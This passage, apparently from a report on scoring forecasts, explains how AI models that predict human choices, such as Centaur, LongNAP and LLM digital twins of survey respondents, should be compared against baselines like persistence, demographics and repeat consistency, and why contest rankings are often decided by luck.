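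A calmer period favors overconfident forecasts. If the share of change days falls from 8% to 2% while the base rate stays the same, persistence scores 0.02 and the old Markov forecast scores 0.025, so persistence appears to have 20% skill over the Markov forecast. Reporting the share of change days in both periods and updating the reference as new days arrive help readers notice such shifts. A bootstrap can't solve this problem because it only resamples days from the test period.

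### How long a contest must run

In a contest that ranks forecasters by score, luck can outweigh small differences in skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 points off with one who knows the true probabilities. If the events are close to coin flips, the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup contest at the University of York by a margin of 0.002, and estimates that it would have taken a margin of about 0.02 to be confident that the winner was the best forecaster.

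One tournament is far too short to separate forecasting skill from luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated match results assuming that a given entrant's forecasts were exactly right. The contest's actual winner would have needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups, to win 95% of the time, and the entrant who came third would have needed about 1,024.

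More entrants make the problem worse. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose probabilities were typically off by anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. They gave nearly the same forecasts and so got similar scores, while some of the many less accurate forecasters happened to err in the right direction often enough to beat them. When even the best forecasters had errors of 5 to 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, but the winner was still often not among the very best. The simulation assumes that forecasters err independently, which Aldous considers unrealistic because real forecasters often rely on the same evidence.

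Linked questions also increase the role of luck. If ten questions depend on one election, a lucky guess about the election counts ten times. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends questions whose outcomes are as uncorrelated as possible. This isn't possible in a contest to forecast one person's days, because the days share the same habits and circumstances.

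Current AI forecasting contests are often too short to rank the leaders. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest in which 173 bots forecast up to 297 scored questions. The average scores of the top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a spread of 5.7 points, but a single bot's confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide on average.

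## Judging AI models that predict a person's next choice

Some AI systems read a record of a person's past choices and give a probability for each possible next choice. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Its training data contained 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In one typical experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines. The researchers rewrote each person's session as a text that began with the instructions and then described, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won.

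Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these texts. The training counted only errors in predicting the keys people pressed, so the model learned to predict choices, not to reproduce instructions. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%, so every test participant was new to the model. But before each prediction, the model received that participant's earlier choices from the same session.

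The score was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the log score with natural logarithms, averaged over responses. A perfect forecast scores 0. Giving equal chances to two options scores 0.693, and to four options 1.386. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of models from cognitive science scored 0.56. In geometric mean, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models gave it about 57%. Centaur's skill against the cognitive models is 21%.

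### The references Centaur beat

The collection contained 14 cognitive and statistical models, most designed for one kind of task. A reinforcement learning model, for example, keeps a running estimate of what each slot machine pays and favors the machine with the higher estimate. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody, so a cautious gambler and a bold one got the same learning rate and taste for risk. Centaur could distinguish them after a few dozen choices because its input included those choices. Some of its lead over the cognitive models may therefore be between-person skill. A fairer reference would refit the cognitive model to each person's earlier choices, since a reference may use any information the forecaster uses.

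Some of the references were also weak. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reran Centaur and listed its scores beside those of the cognitive models and of equal chances. These are four of the tasks where Centaur's lead was largest:

| Task | Equal chances | Cognitive model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which trees to plant in two gardens | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
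| Learning several reward tasks together | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Judging a quantity from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| Searching 30 options with related payoffs | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 |

In the first task, the cognitive model did worse than giving both options a 50% chance. In the second, its error was only about 5% lower than that of equal chances. Centaur beat equal chances by a wide margin in all four tasks, so it has real skill, but its lead over the cognitive models overstates that skill.

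The published significance test makes the lead look more certain than it is. It has 1,985,732 degrees of freedom, the number you get by treating 992,867 responses for each of two models as independent and unpaired, but choices by the same person are not independent. The lead would probably survive a test that averaged by person, because the test set has thousands of people and the lead appears in almost every experiment.

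In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, Centaur's whole lead over the cognitive models came from the record of the person's other choices in the session. Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for each experiment, the best score anyone could expect given that people don't always answer the same question the same way. Centaur scored well above the ceiling, which is possible because the estimate ignores patterns across a person's choices. When the researchers had Centaur predict each response separately, without the person's other choices, it only matched the cognitive models.

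### Does Centaur use the task?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from sequential dependence, the tendency of one choice to resemble or follow from earlier ones. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no psychological task. When the researchers removed the choice history, Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks.

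Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks in the table with three altered versions of the text. The first left out the instructions, the second replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, and the third kept only the keys the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with each of the first two versions, and on two tasks with the third. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

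Liu and Ding's results support a weaker conclusion. The cognitive models are easy to beat on these four tasks, as the table shows. Without instructions, the text still describes each tree and the points the person won for planting it, which is enough to work out the task. The false instruction is a poor test of a forecaster because the record shows that the person also pressed other keys, and a forecaster should go by the record. They also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of what they removed.

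Oh and Gobet replied with a larger test. They trained their own models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text in steps, for eight models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of the gain over equal chances survived, which they call retention:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

$k$ is the number of options, so $\ln k$ is the score of a forecast that gives every option an equal chance. A retention of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than that forecast.

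| Text the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Replacing the details with placeholders such as "some points" caused 75.7% of the total loss, and removing the instructions caused 12.5%. Oh and Gobet concluded that choice history alone does not explain their models' accuracy. They accept that Xie and Zhu's result holds on the two sequential tasks in that study, but say it does not hold on average.

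They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The predictions hardly changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because each trial is independent. The predictions changed in the task about payments now or later, where the experimenters set each offer according to the person's previous answer. The models had learned when order matters, but they could still have used each person's general tendencies in both tasks, since shuffling leaves those intact.

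### Removing an input and training without it

A forecaster with no information can give every option an equal chance and get a retention of 0. A model falls below 0 only by being confident and wrong, which is a failure of calibration, so a retention of −0.26 does not show that past choices contain no information. Oh and Gobet's models were trained on complete texts and then given texts unlike any in their training.

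The walker example shows how large the effect can be. Model A uses yesterday's entry and the warning sign, and its Brier score is 0.0635. Suppose someone deletes yesterday's entry and the software reads the blank as "no walk". Model A then forecasts 0.2 every day and scores 0.52, about twice as bad as a coin flip's 0.25. Model C, which was trained without yesterday's entry, scores 0.158. As a share of Model A's original gain over the coin flip, the damaged model retains −145% and Model C retains 49%. Only Model C's score shows how much the warning sign is worth without yesterday's entry.

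Averaging can also lower retention. Oh and Gobet's figure is a mean of 27 ratios, and a ratio becomes extreme when the full model is only slightly better than chance. If a model's loss on a two-option task, where chance is 0.69, rises from 0.60 to 0.90 after the change, its retention is −2.2.

To measure how well past choices alone predict the next one, researchers have to train a competing model on choices alone. Xie (2026), who co-wrote the earlier critique, did this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* with simulated players, whose rules are known exactly. Each player chose 200 times among four slot machines with drifting payoffs. In the most relevant version, players learned from their winnings and chose the machine they currently rated best 92.5% of the time. Their past choices had no direct influence on the next one.

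Xie trained one copy of Llama 3.1 70B on choices and rewards, and another on choices alone, and tested both on new players:

| Forecast | NLL | Share of the full model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1.386 | 0% |
| Last choice only | about 0.67 | about 73% |
| All past choices | 0.475 | 92% |
| Past choices and rewards | 0.392 | 100% |
| The players' true rule | 0.356 | 104% |

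The figure for the last choice alone comes from the training players and is only a rough guide to what a Markov forecast would score. Rewards drove every deliberate choice, but the choice-only model still keeps 92% of the gain because past choices reflect what players learned from the rewards. A player who keeps returning to one machine has probably been winning there, and a player who has just left one has probably been losing. In another simulated task, where players searched a grid of 25 squares, the choice-only model kept 81% of the gain.

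Xie compared the choice-only models with four simple rules: how often players chose each machine, the chance of repeating the last choice, a Markov forecast, and the chance of repeating a choice from a fixed number of trials back. The choice-only models beat all four at every setting. A researcher who had tested the full model only against simple rules could therefore have credited its lead to its use of rewards, when much of that lead came from longer patterns in the choices.

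Xie also altered the trained models' inputs. Replacing each player's rewards with another player's raised the score of the model trained on rewards only from 0.392 to 0.586, but it raised the score of the players' true rule from 0.356 to 2.423. By Oh and Gobet's formula, the trained model retains 80% and the true rule −101%. The players used only their winnings to choose, but an analyst who saw only the trained model's result might conclude that they barely used them.

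Deleting information can also make a model's predictions worse when people didn't use that information. At a setting where rewards had no influence on the players, deleting the rewards still made one smaller neural network worse by 0.257, presumably because the shorter text was unfamiliar. The size of such a loss therefore depends on the model and the kind of alteration, as well as on how people chose.

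### What this means for claims of understanding

None of these studies trained a model on only the past choices in Centaur's data, so nobody knows how much of Centaur's score depends on the task. Such a model would be the right reference, in place of the Markov forecast, for testing the claim that a model uses what people saw and won. Any remaining gain by the full model would be resolution added beyond what the choice history provides.

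A small remaining gain would not prove that the model makes no use of the task, or that people ignored it. In Xie's simulation the gain is only 0.083, because the choices already contained most of the useful information in the rewards. A large gain would be more informative, since it could come only from information that is not in the choices.

Scoring trials where the two sources disagree would be more revealing. For example, someone who has chosen the same machine ten times and has just suffered an unusually large loss is more likely to switch, but a choice-only model has no data on the loss. The researcher can select these trials by the size of the loss and keep the score proper, because the loss is known before the next choice. If Centaur has learned how people respond to rewards, its lead over the rival should be largest on these trials, just as Model A's lead is largest on the warned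 days.

A model that predicts people's choices well can still respond to changes differently than they do. Xie swapped the rewards and compared the resulting change in each model's probabilities with the change under the players' true rule. On the four-machine task, a simple reinforcement learning model predicted worse than the trained Llama (0.556 against 0.392), but its response to the swap was closer to the true rule's. On the grid task, Llama predicted better and its response was also closer to the true rule's.

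Some researchers object to calling Centaur a model of cognition, however good its predictions are. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is heading toward a "unified model of behavior" without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained on behavior that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar objection about a task in which people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and look for treasure. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, while others work out which ship leads to the better planet. Centaur reproduces this mix of strategies but has no explicit mechanism for working out where a ship leads.

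Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people make a choice. They defend the more modest use of estimating how much of people's behavior is predictable. If a theory scores far below the model on some task, the theory is missing a real pattern. But part of the gap may come from habits such as repeating the last key, which a theory of how people weigh gambles has no reason to include. Testing a model that sees only the person's past choices would show how large that part is.

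Centaur didn't explain its predictions, but Binz and colleagues used them to improve an explanation of how people choose. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of different reliability. Another AI model suggested that people count positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break ties. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule predicted badly, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A formula that combined counting ratings and following the best expert, with a weight on each, fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and a reader can understand it.

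### Predicting one step ahead or simulating a whole session

For every score so far, the model receives the person's actual last choice before it predicts the next one. In a free simulation, it receives its own last choice instead, so it generates the whole session. Trying out an experiment on artificial participants requires free simulation.

Persistence can predict the next day well but simulate a person badly. One step ahead, it is right on 92% of the walker's days, but when left to run freely, it repeats its first entry forever. A Markov model that draws each day at random from its probabilities simulates a person who walks on about 80% of days and changes on about 80 days in 1,000, like the real person. If the same model always takes the likelier option, it makes the same forecasts as persistence.

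Researchers should judge a simulation by whether it reproduces patterns in real behavior, such as how often people change and how they respond to a loss, rather than by whether it matches the real record day by day. The randomly drawn Markov simulation is as realistic as possible, yet it would agree with the real person's record on only 68% of days, while a simulated person who walked every day would agree on 80%.

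Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in three tasks and found that it produced humanlike patterns. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices left. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both sought out the less familiar machine to a similar degree.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They used a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapped after 50 trials. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts a learner's choices reasonably well because it mainly misses the switch, but it fails to adapt when it has to make its own choices. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than plain Llama did, but adapted more weakly than Llama when making its own, and in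 some runs it never switched. The learner was also simulated, so the result concerns adaptation to rewards rather than human behavior.

Namazova and colleagues also repeated the horizon task and compared Centaur with real people. People explore more when they have more choices left, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Centaur's one-step predictions were about as good as a cognitive model's, but its free simulations did not show this effect.

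Hou (2026) found the same gap in *S1CogBench*, a test of fast decision models on 24 psychology tasks. People were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the machine they had tried less when they had six choices left instead of one. The eight models, given the same histories, predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. One of them, Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, had an NLL of 0.409 on the task, almost equal to the 0.400 of a fitted reinforcement learning model. Its average score therefore did not show that it had missed the effect the experiment was designed to measure. The human figure comes from only six people, but all eight models fell short of it by a statistically significant margin.

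On a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without notice, Minitaur was the best of seven freely available models at predicting people's choices. But its NLL was 1.344, barely better than the 1.386 from giving every option the same probability, while a cognitive model fitted to other people scored 0.840. On a slot-machine task where the better machine kept changing, Minitaur played by itself and chose the same machine on all 800 trials. It gave that machine a probability of between 56% and 93%, so drawing choices at random from its probabilities would have produced some switches. Researchers should report how they turn probabilities into choices, because a simulation tests that method along with the model.

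### Predicting the next action on a phone

Laboratory tasks offer a few options at a time, while people using their phones have almost unlimited options. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues tried to predict what phone users do next in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026). They used screenshots from 20 people over four weeks, totaling about 1,800 hours of use. An AI model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

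The LongNAP system receives a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight, which cover roughly two minutes. It writes a short note on what the person seems to be doing, uses the note to search its memory of that person's past behavior, and then predicts. The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data, used the third week for checking, and tested on the fourth.

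Because two descriptions of the same action rarely use the same words, another language model judged how similar each predicted sequence was to the real one, from 0 to 1:

| Forecast | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Small model, recent actions only | 0.18 |
| Small model, with similar past episodes | 0.20 |
| Small model, trained to imitate the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, recent actions only | 0.26 |
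| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with similar past episodes | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

LongNAP builds on the same small model as the first three rows. It beat the best alternative for all 20 people, by 0.04 to 0.17, so chance is not a plausible explanation. About 17% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, meaning they broadly matched what the person did. On people it had not trained on, its lead over the best alternative shrank from 39% to 13%.

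Part of LongNAP's lead may come from its training, which rewarded it for high marks from the same judge that scored the test. The alternatives were not trained this way. In a check by two of the paper's authors, LongNAP's prediction won 79% of side-by-side comparisons, so the model did not merely learn to score well with that judge.

All the alternatives are language models. The list has no simple forecast, such as a rule that repeats the person's last eight actions, a rule that always predicts the person's most common actions, or a Markov forecast that looks up what has usually followed the current action. A language model asked what happens next may well predict something new when predicting more of the same would have scored better.

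At this time scale, predicting that people will repeat what they were doing could work well. Someone who has been scrolling through videos for four minutes will often still be scrolling two minutes later, just as the students in Copenhagen were usually still in the same place 15 minutes later. In one example from the paper, a person alternates between a cricket match and a work page, and two of the eight actions occur twice.

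The results for individual people also suggest that routine matters. Gemini, using only recent actions, scored between 0.21 and 0.29 for 18 of the 20 people, but 0.40 and 0.41 for the other two. One of those two used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. LongNAP also reached its highest score, 0.46, for these two people, but beat the best alternative by only 0.04 and 0.05. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that a complex system adds less for people who repeat similar tasks every day.

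They also tested LongNAP with some of its parts removed, retraining it each time to avoid giving a trained model unfamiliar inputs. For five of the people, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 without the memory search and to 0.30 without the written reasoning. Both parts therefore help LongNAP, but these tests don't measure how far it is ahead of a forecast of "more of the same". The researchers could measure that by having the judge score each person's previous eight actions as if they were a prediction, for the same test week.

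## Judging AI copies of individual people

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from earlier choices in the same task. A digital twin is a language model that receives someone's interview or past survey answers and then answers other questions as that person would, which is harder. Companies already sell twins as stand-ins for customers in market research. Sellers and critics usually argue about figures from two studies.

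Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers told a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to imitate each person, giving it the person's transcript, survey answers or both, but withholding the answers it had to predict. On 150 GSS questions, the simulations given both picked the person's actual answer 72.8% of the time. The participants repeated their own answer 79.5% of the time, so the simulations reached 92% of that rate.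 An earlier version of the study, which used an older model and interviews alone, became known for a ratio of 85%. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The study held back 88 questions, mostly classic experiments on biased judgment plus a pricing survey, and later asked the participants those questions again. The accuracy measure gives partial credit, so an AI twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that the participants' own repeated answers averaged.

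### Dividing by repeat consistency

Repeat consistency is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Dividing a twin's accuracy by it makes sense, because a twin can hardly match answers that the person doesn't stick to. But the division raises every forecaster's score, including the worst. Random guessing gets 35% of the GSS answers right, which becomes 44%. Always giving the sample's most common answer gets 59.3%, which becomes 75%. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, random guessing scores 59.2% because of the partial credit, which becomes 72%. A twin at 88% is therefore much closer to random guessing than it seems.

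Repeat consistency is also the accuracy of the persistence forecast, which predicts that a person will repeat their earlier answer to the same question. A ratio below one means that the twin does worse than this forecast. On the GSS questions, the best twins were wrong 27.2% of the time and the persistence forecast was wrong 20.5% of the time, so the twins' skill against persistence is −33%. In *Twin-2K-500* it is −55%.

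The comparison covers only two weeks. For 118 of 131 GSS questions, Park and colleagues found that answers two weeks apart were more strongly correlated than answers two years apart had been in other researchers' work. Over a longer gap, a person's earlier answers are a weaker baseline for an AI copy to beat, but the copy is also less accurate because its interview is older.

Many papers treat repeat consistency as a ceiling, but a forecaster can exceed it. Someone who is undecided and says "yes" 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats their answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Always forecasting "yes" is right 80% of the time, which is 118% of that consistency. Memory can raise repeat consistency, because people may repeat an answer from two weeks ago just because they remember it. Park and colleagues suspect that this raised their figure.

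### Measuring from a floor

A better measure subtracts the score of a simple forecast, the floor, before dividing:

$$\frac{\text{twin} - \text{floor}}{\text{repeat consistency} - \text{floor}}$$

The measure is the twin's skill score divided by the skill score of the person's own earlier answer, both calculated against the same floor. A value of 0 means the twin does no better than the floor, and 1 means it does as well as the earlier answer. The measure also works for errors, where lower is better, because the twin's and the earlier answer's differences from the floor both change sign.

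Where no earlier answer exists, the natural floor is the commonest answer or a prediction from demographics such as age, sex, race and politics. With the commonest answer as the floor, the best twins of Park and colleagues score (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 67% on the GSS. The same formula gives these results for the rest of their tests:

| Test | Twins | Repeat | Rescaled, floor is random guessing | Floor is the commonest or average answer | Floor is a demographic twin |
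|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS (accuracy) | 72.8% | 79.5% | 85% | 67% | 65% |
| Personality traits (error) | 0.467 | 0.298 | 74% | 52% | 52% |
| Economic games (error) | 0.287 | 0.208 | 56% | about −10% | −20% |

In the games, people decided how much money to share, invest or contribute to a common pot. The AI twins predicted these amounts much better than random guessing did, but worse than a forecast that everyone would choose the average amount.

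The rescaled measure also shows improvement more clearly than the ratio does. When Park and colleagues replaced the older GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy of twins given only an interview rose from 65.6% to 69.4%. This raised the ratio from 82% to 87% and the rescaled score from 31% to 50%.

Finding the most common answers in a sample requires surveying it first, so Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS. On the 132 questions they could compare, these were right 56.3% of the time, against 57.2% for the sample's own most common answers, so the baseline barely changes.

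In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues report only one floor, random guessing, which gives the twins a score of (71.7 − 59.2)/(81.7 − 59.2) = 56%. That floor is too low for a measure with partial credit. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, a random guess scores 67% on average and always choosing the middle scores 75%. With a sensible floor, the twins would probably score well below 56%.

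### Telling one person from another

Many of the same researchers then put their own twins through a harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. They compared twins that had each person's 500 answers with versions of the model that had less information:

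| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins were not more accurate than the demographic ones by a statistically significant margin. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance between people. This correlation is still higher than the 0.15 from demographics, so the 500 answers did add some information about individuals. That information barely improves accuracy, because a model that gives everyone a middling answer is rarely far off.

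Correlations in this field can look much higher, depending on how researchers calculate them. For each question, Peng and colleagues check whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. For their main personality result, Park and colleagues check whether each twin ranks its person's five traits correctly, and their interview twins get a correlation of 0.83. But most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin with the average profile would also do well. A twin with only demographic facts gets 0.73.

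Across people, the interview twins' correlation on the same traits is 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the participants' repeated answers. In the economic games, the twins' correlation falls from 0.48 to 0.11 when it is measured across people. The 0.48 mostly reflects which games lead people to give larger amounts, and the 0.11 mostly reflects how well the twins' answers separate generous people from stingy ones.

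Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they built twins from the *Twin-2K-500* data with six other models. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks the correlations were within the range that random answers would produce. The twins' predictions were also too high for people at the low end of a scale and too low for those at the high end, which suggests the twins stayed too close to the middle.

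A model can keep its errors low without any information about a person by predicting values near the population average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each author. Answers based on the posts were not consistently more accurate than answers a model gave without them, or than values drawn from the general population's scores. Predictions were best for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the models often stayed close to central values, and longer writing samples did not reliably help.

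Even the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes, so a narrow spread is not always a fault. When their correlation with the outcomes is 0.20, they vary only a fifth as much. On GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' best twins varied 87% as much as the participants, about the same as a conventional statistical model's predictions (85%). Twins with only demographic facts varied 70% as much. The narrow spread matters when someone uses the twins as a simulated sample, because the sample will contain too few people with unusual views.

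Park and colleagues also ran a check that avoids the problems with both accuracy and correlation. For 200 participants, they had the model give a probability for every possible answer and scored these probabilities with the Brier score, using the share of the sample that gave each answer as the reference. Twins with only demographic facts had a skill of 3%, and twins with interviews and surveys had 28%. All were almost perfectly calibrated, so the difference in skill comes from resolution, which is how well the twins tell people apart.

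### Predicting later answers

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested twins over a longer time, using a panel of Dutch households whose members answer surveys year after year. The twins received the answers people gave before 2023 and predicted the same people's answers from 2023 on. Each of the two tests included 500 people.

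In the test on the panel's regular questionnaires, a model with no personal information matched 47.8% of the answers. The best model matched 51.5% with background facts such as age, income and household, and 53.6% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. Years of survey history added about two points to what demographics alone achieved. The twins improved much more on the model without personal information in matching the overall distribution of answers. That model's distance from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.53, and the best twins' was 0.30.

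These questionnaires repeat from wave to wave, so most members had probably answered the same questions before. Jia and colleagues gave the twins only members' answers to one-off surveys on other topics, and compared them with a model that had no personal data. That is a fair test of whether a twin can use a person's answers on some topics to predict their answers on others. But a survey firm that wants to predict a member's answers this year should first look up their previous ones, and the study does not show how far the twins fall short of a forecast that repeats those answers.

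There is also little evidence that twins can predict when people will change their minds. Zhang and Ma used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic and told the models the date and what was happening at the time. Accuracy hardly changed, and for one model it stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever they put in the prompt.

### Changing the floor or the ceiling

The choice of ceiling changes the size of a rescaled score, but it can't turn a gain into a loss as long as the ceiling is above the floor. The 67% on the GSS would rise to 81% if memory inflated the participants' consistency and the proper ceiling is 76%. It would fall to 53% if a forecaster who knew each person's stable tendencies could reach 85%. "Two thirds of the way" is therefore a rough figure, but the twins do clearly better than guessing the most common answer under all three ceilings.

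The choice of floor can change the conclusion. Peng and colleagues did not repeat their 19 studies, so they have no ceiling of their own. If we use the 81.7% ceiling from *Twin-2K-500*, which covers different questions, the twins score 63% with random guessing as the floor, 17% with the model given no personal information, and 3% with demographics.

On the GSS, the twins beat every floor that doesn't use the person's earlier answer. In the economic games, they beat only random guessing. In both studies that asked people the same questions twice, the twins lost to persistence, which predicts that people will repeat their earlier answers. That result doesn't depend on a floor. Even the most accurate model from Park and colleagues, which they trained on other participants' answers to the same GSS questions, reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the earlier answers.

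A twin may still add information to a person's earlier answer, because a single answer is a noisy guide to what they think and the twin draws on many other answers. Fitting the new answer on both the earlier answer and the twin's forecast, as in the test for added information, would show whether the twin's weight is above zero.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

Defenders of twins reasonably object to the comparison with persistence because people want twins mainly for new questions. A company testing an advertisement has no earlier answers to repeat. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from existing household surveys, argues that a twin can be an incomplete copy of someone as long as it is close enough to be useful.

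Park and colleagues' results are encouraging for this use. Their best twins beat demographic twins by 12 points without training on anyone's answers to the target questions. They also matched a conventional statistical model (72.6%) trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. With 200 other people's answers per question, the conventional model reached 69.8%, about the same as twins with only an interview. A twin can thus replace a survey of a few hundred people when the aim is to predict an individual's answer.

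But the "new" questions in that study were close to what the model already had. The twins with survey data were given the person's other GSS answers, and the researchers estimated that the interviews stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The information in *Twin-2K-500* was mostly personality scales and reasoning tests, and it barely improved accuracy on questions about news and job applications. Detailed data seem to help when they cover the subject of the question. Zhang and Ma found direct evidence of this for personality, where a small set of relevant answers did nearly as well as the full record.

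Presenting the same data differently helps less. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote the answers of 100 *Twin-2K-500* participants as profiles of their background, decision-making style and preferences. Accuracy rose by about 1.2 points with each of two models. When they weighted all 17 tasks equally instead of all questions, only one of the two gains remained significant.

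Cost is another argument for twins. Park and colleagues estimate that an answer from their best twins costs less than one cent, compared with about 12 cents for an answer from a participant. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of questions. If that money pays only for creating the twin, each twin has to answer roughly 550 questions before it saves money.

### Averages and pilot studies

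Many users only need the results for groups to be right, not those for individuals. For groups, a persistence forecast assumes that the public will answer as it did in the last survey. The 2022 GSS was closer to the distribution of the participants' answers in 2024 than any of the twins were. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the distance was 0.071 for the old survey and 0.106 for the best twins. For questions that a good survey has already asked, the old survey is the better source and is free.

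For new questions, the twins' averages are only a rough guide. Across 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the average twin answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which they calculate is about as precise as asking ten people. Some errors are much larger. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused it, but 4% of the twins did.

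Twins may be more useful for deciding which experiments to run. Park and colleagues had participants and twins take part in five published experiments, and the effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are very few, and the best twins exaggerated the typical effect almost fivefold. A researcher who used the interview twins to plan the four experiments with a clear effect would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, when the real effects require 21 to 145, and would probably miss the effects.

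### How many respondents a twin can replace

If twins carry information about individuals, a survey can use them to save respondents without trusting their answers. Suppose a researcher has twins of a large population and asks the question of only $n$ real people. The researcher takes those people's average answer, then adjusts it for the difference between their twins' average and the whole population's twin average. If the adjustment has the best possible weight, the variance of the estimate is approximately

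$$\frac{(1 - c^2)\,V}{n}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of people's answers and $c$ is the correlation between people and their twins. Without twins, the variance of the estimate is $V/n$. With the correlation of 0.20 from the 19 studies, $1 - c^2$ is 0.96, so 96 people with twins give the same precision as 100 people without them. On the GSS questions with ordered answers, the best twins of Park and colleagues had a correlation of 0.64, measured by a method that tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation. With a correlation of 0.64, 59 people with twins would give the same precision as 100 without them.

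The twins' average answer doesn't appear in the formula. Twins that always answer one point too high would give the same saving without that bias, because the real answers reveal it. Shuffling the answers among the twins would leave the twins' average and spread unchanged, but $c$ would fall to zero and the saving would disappear.

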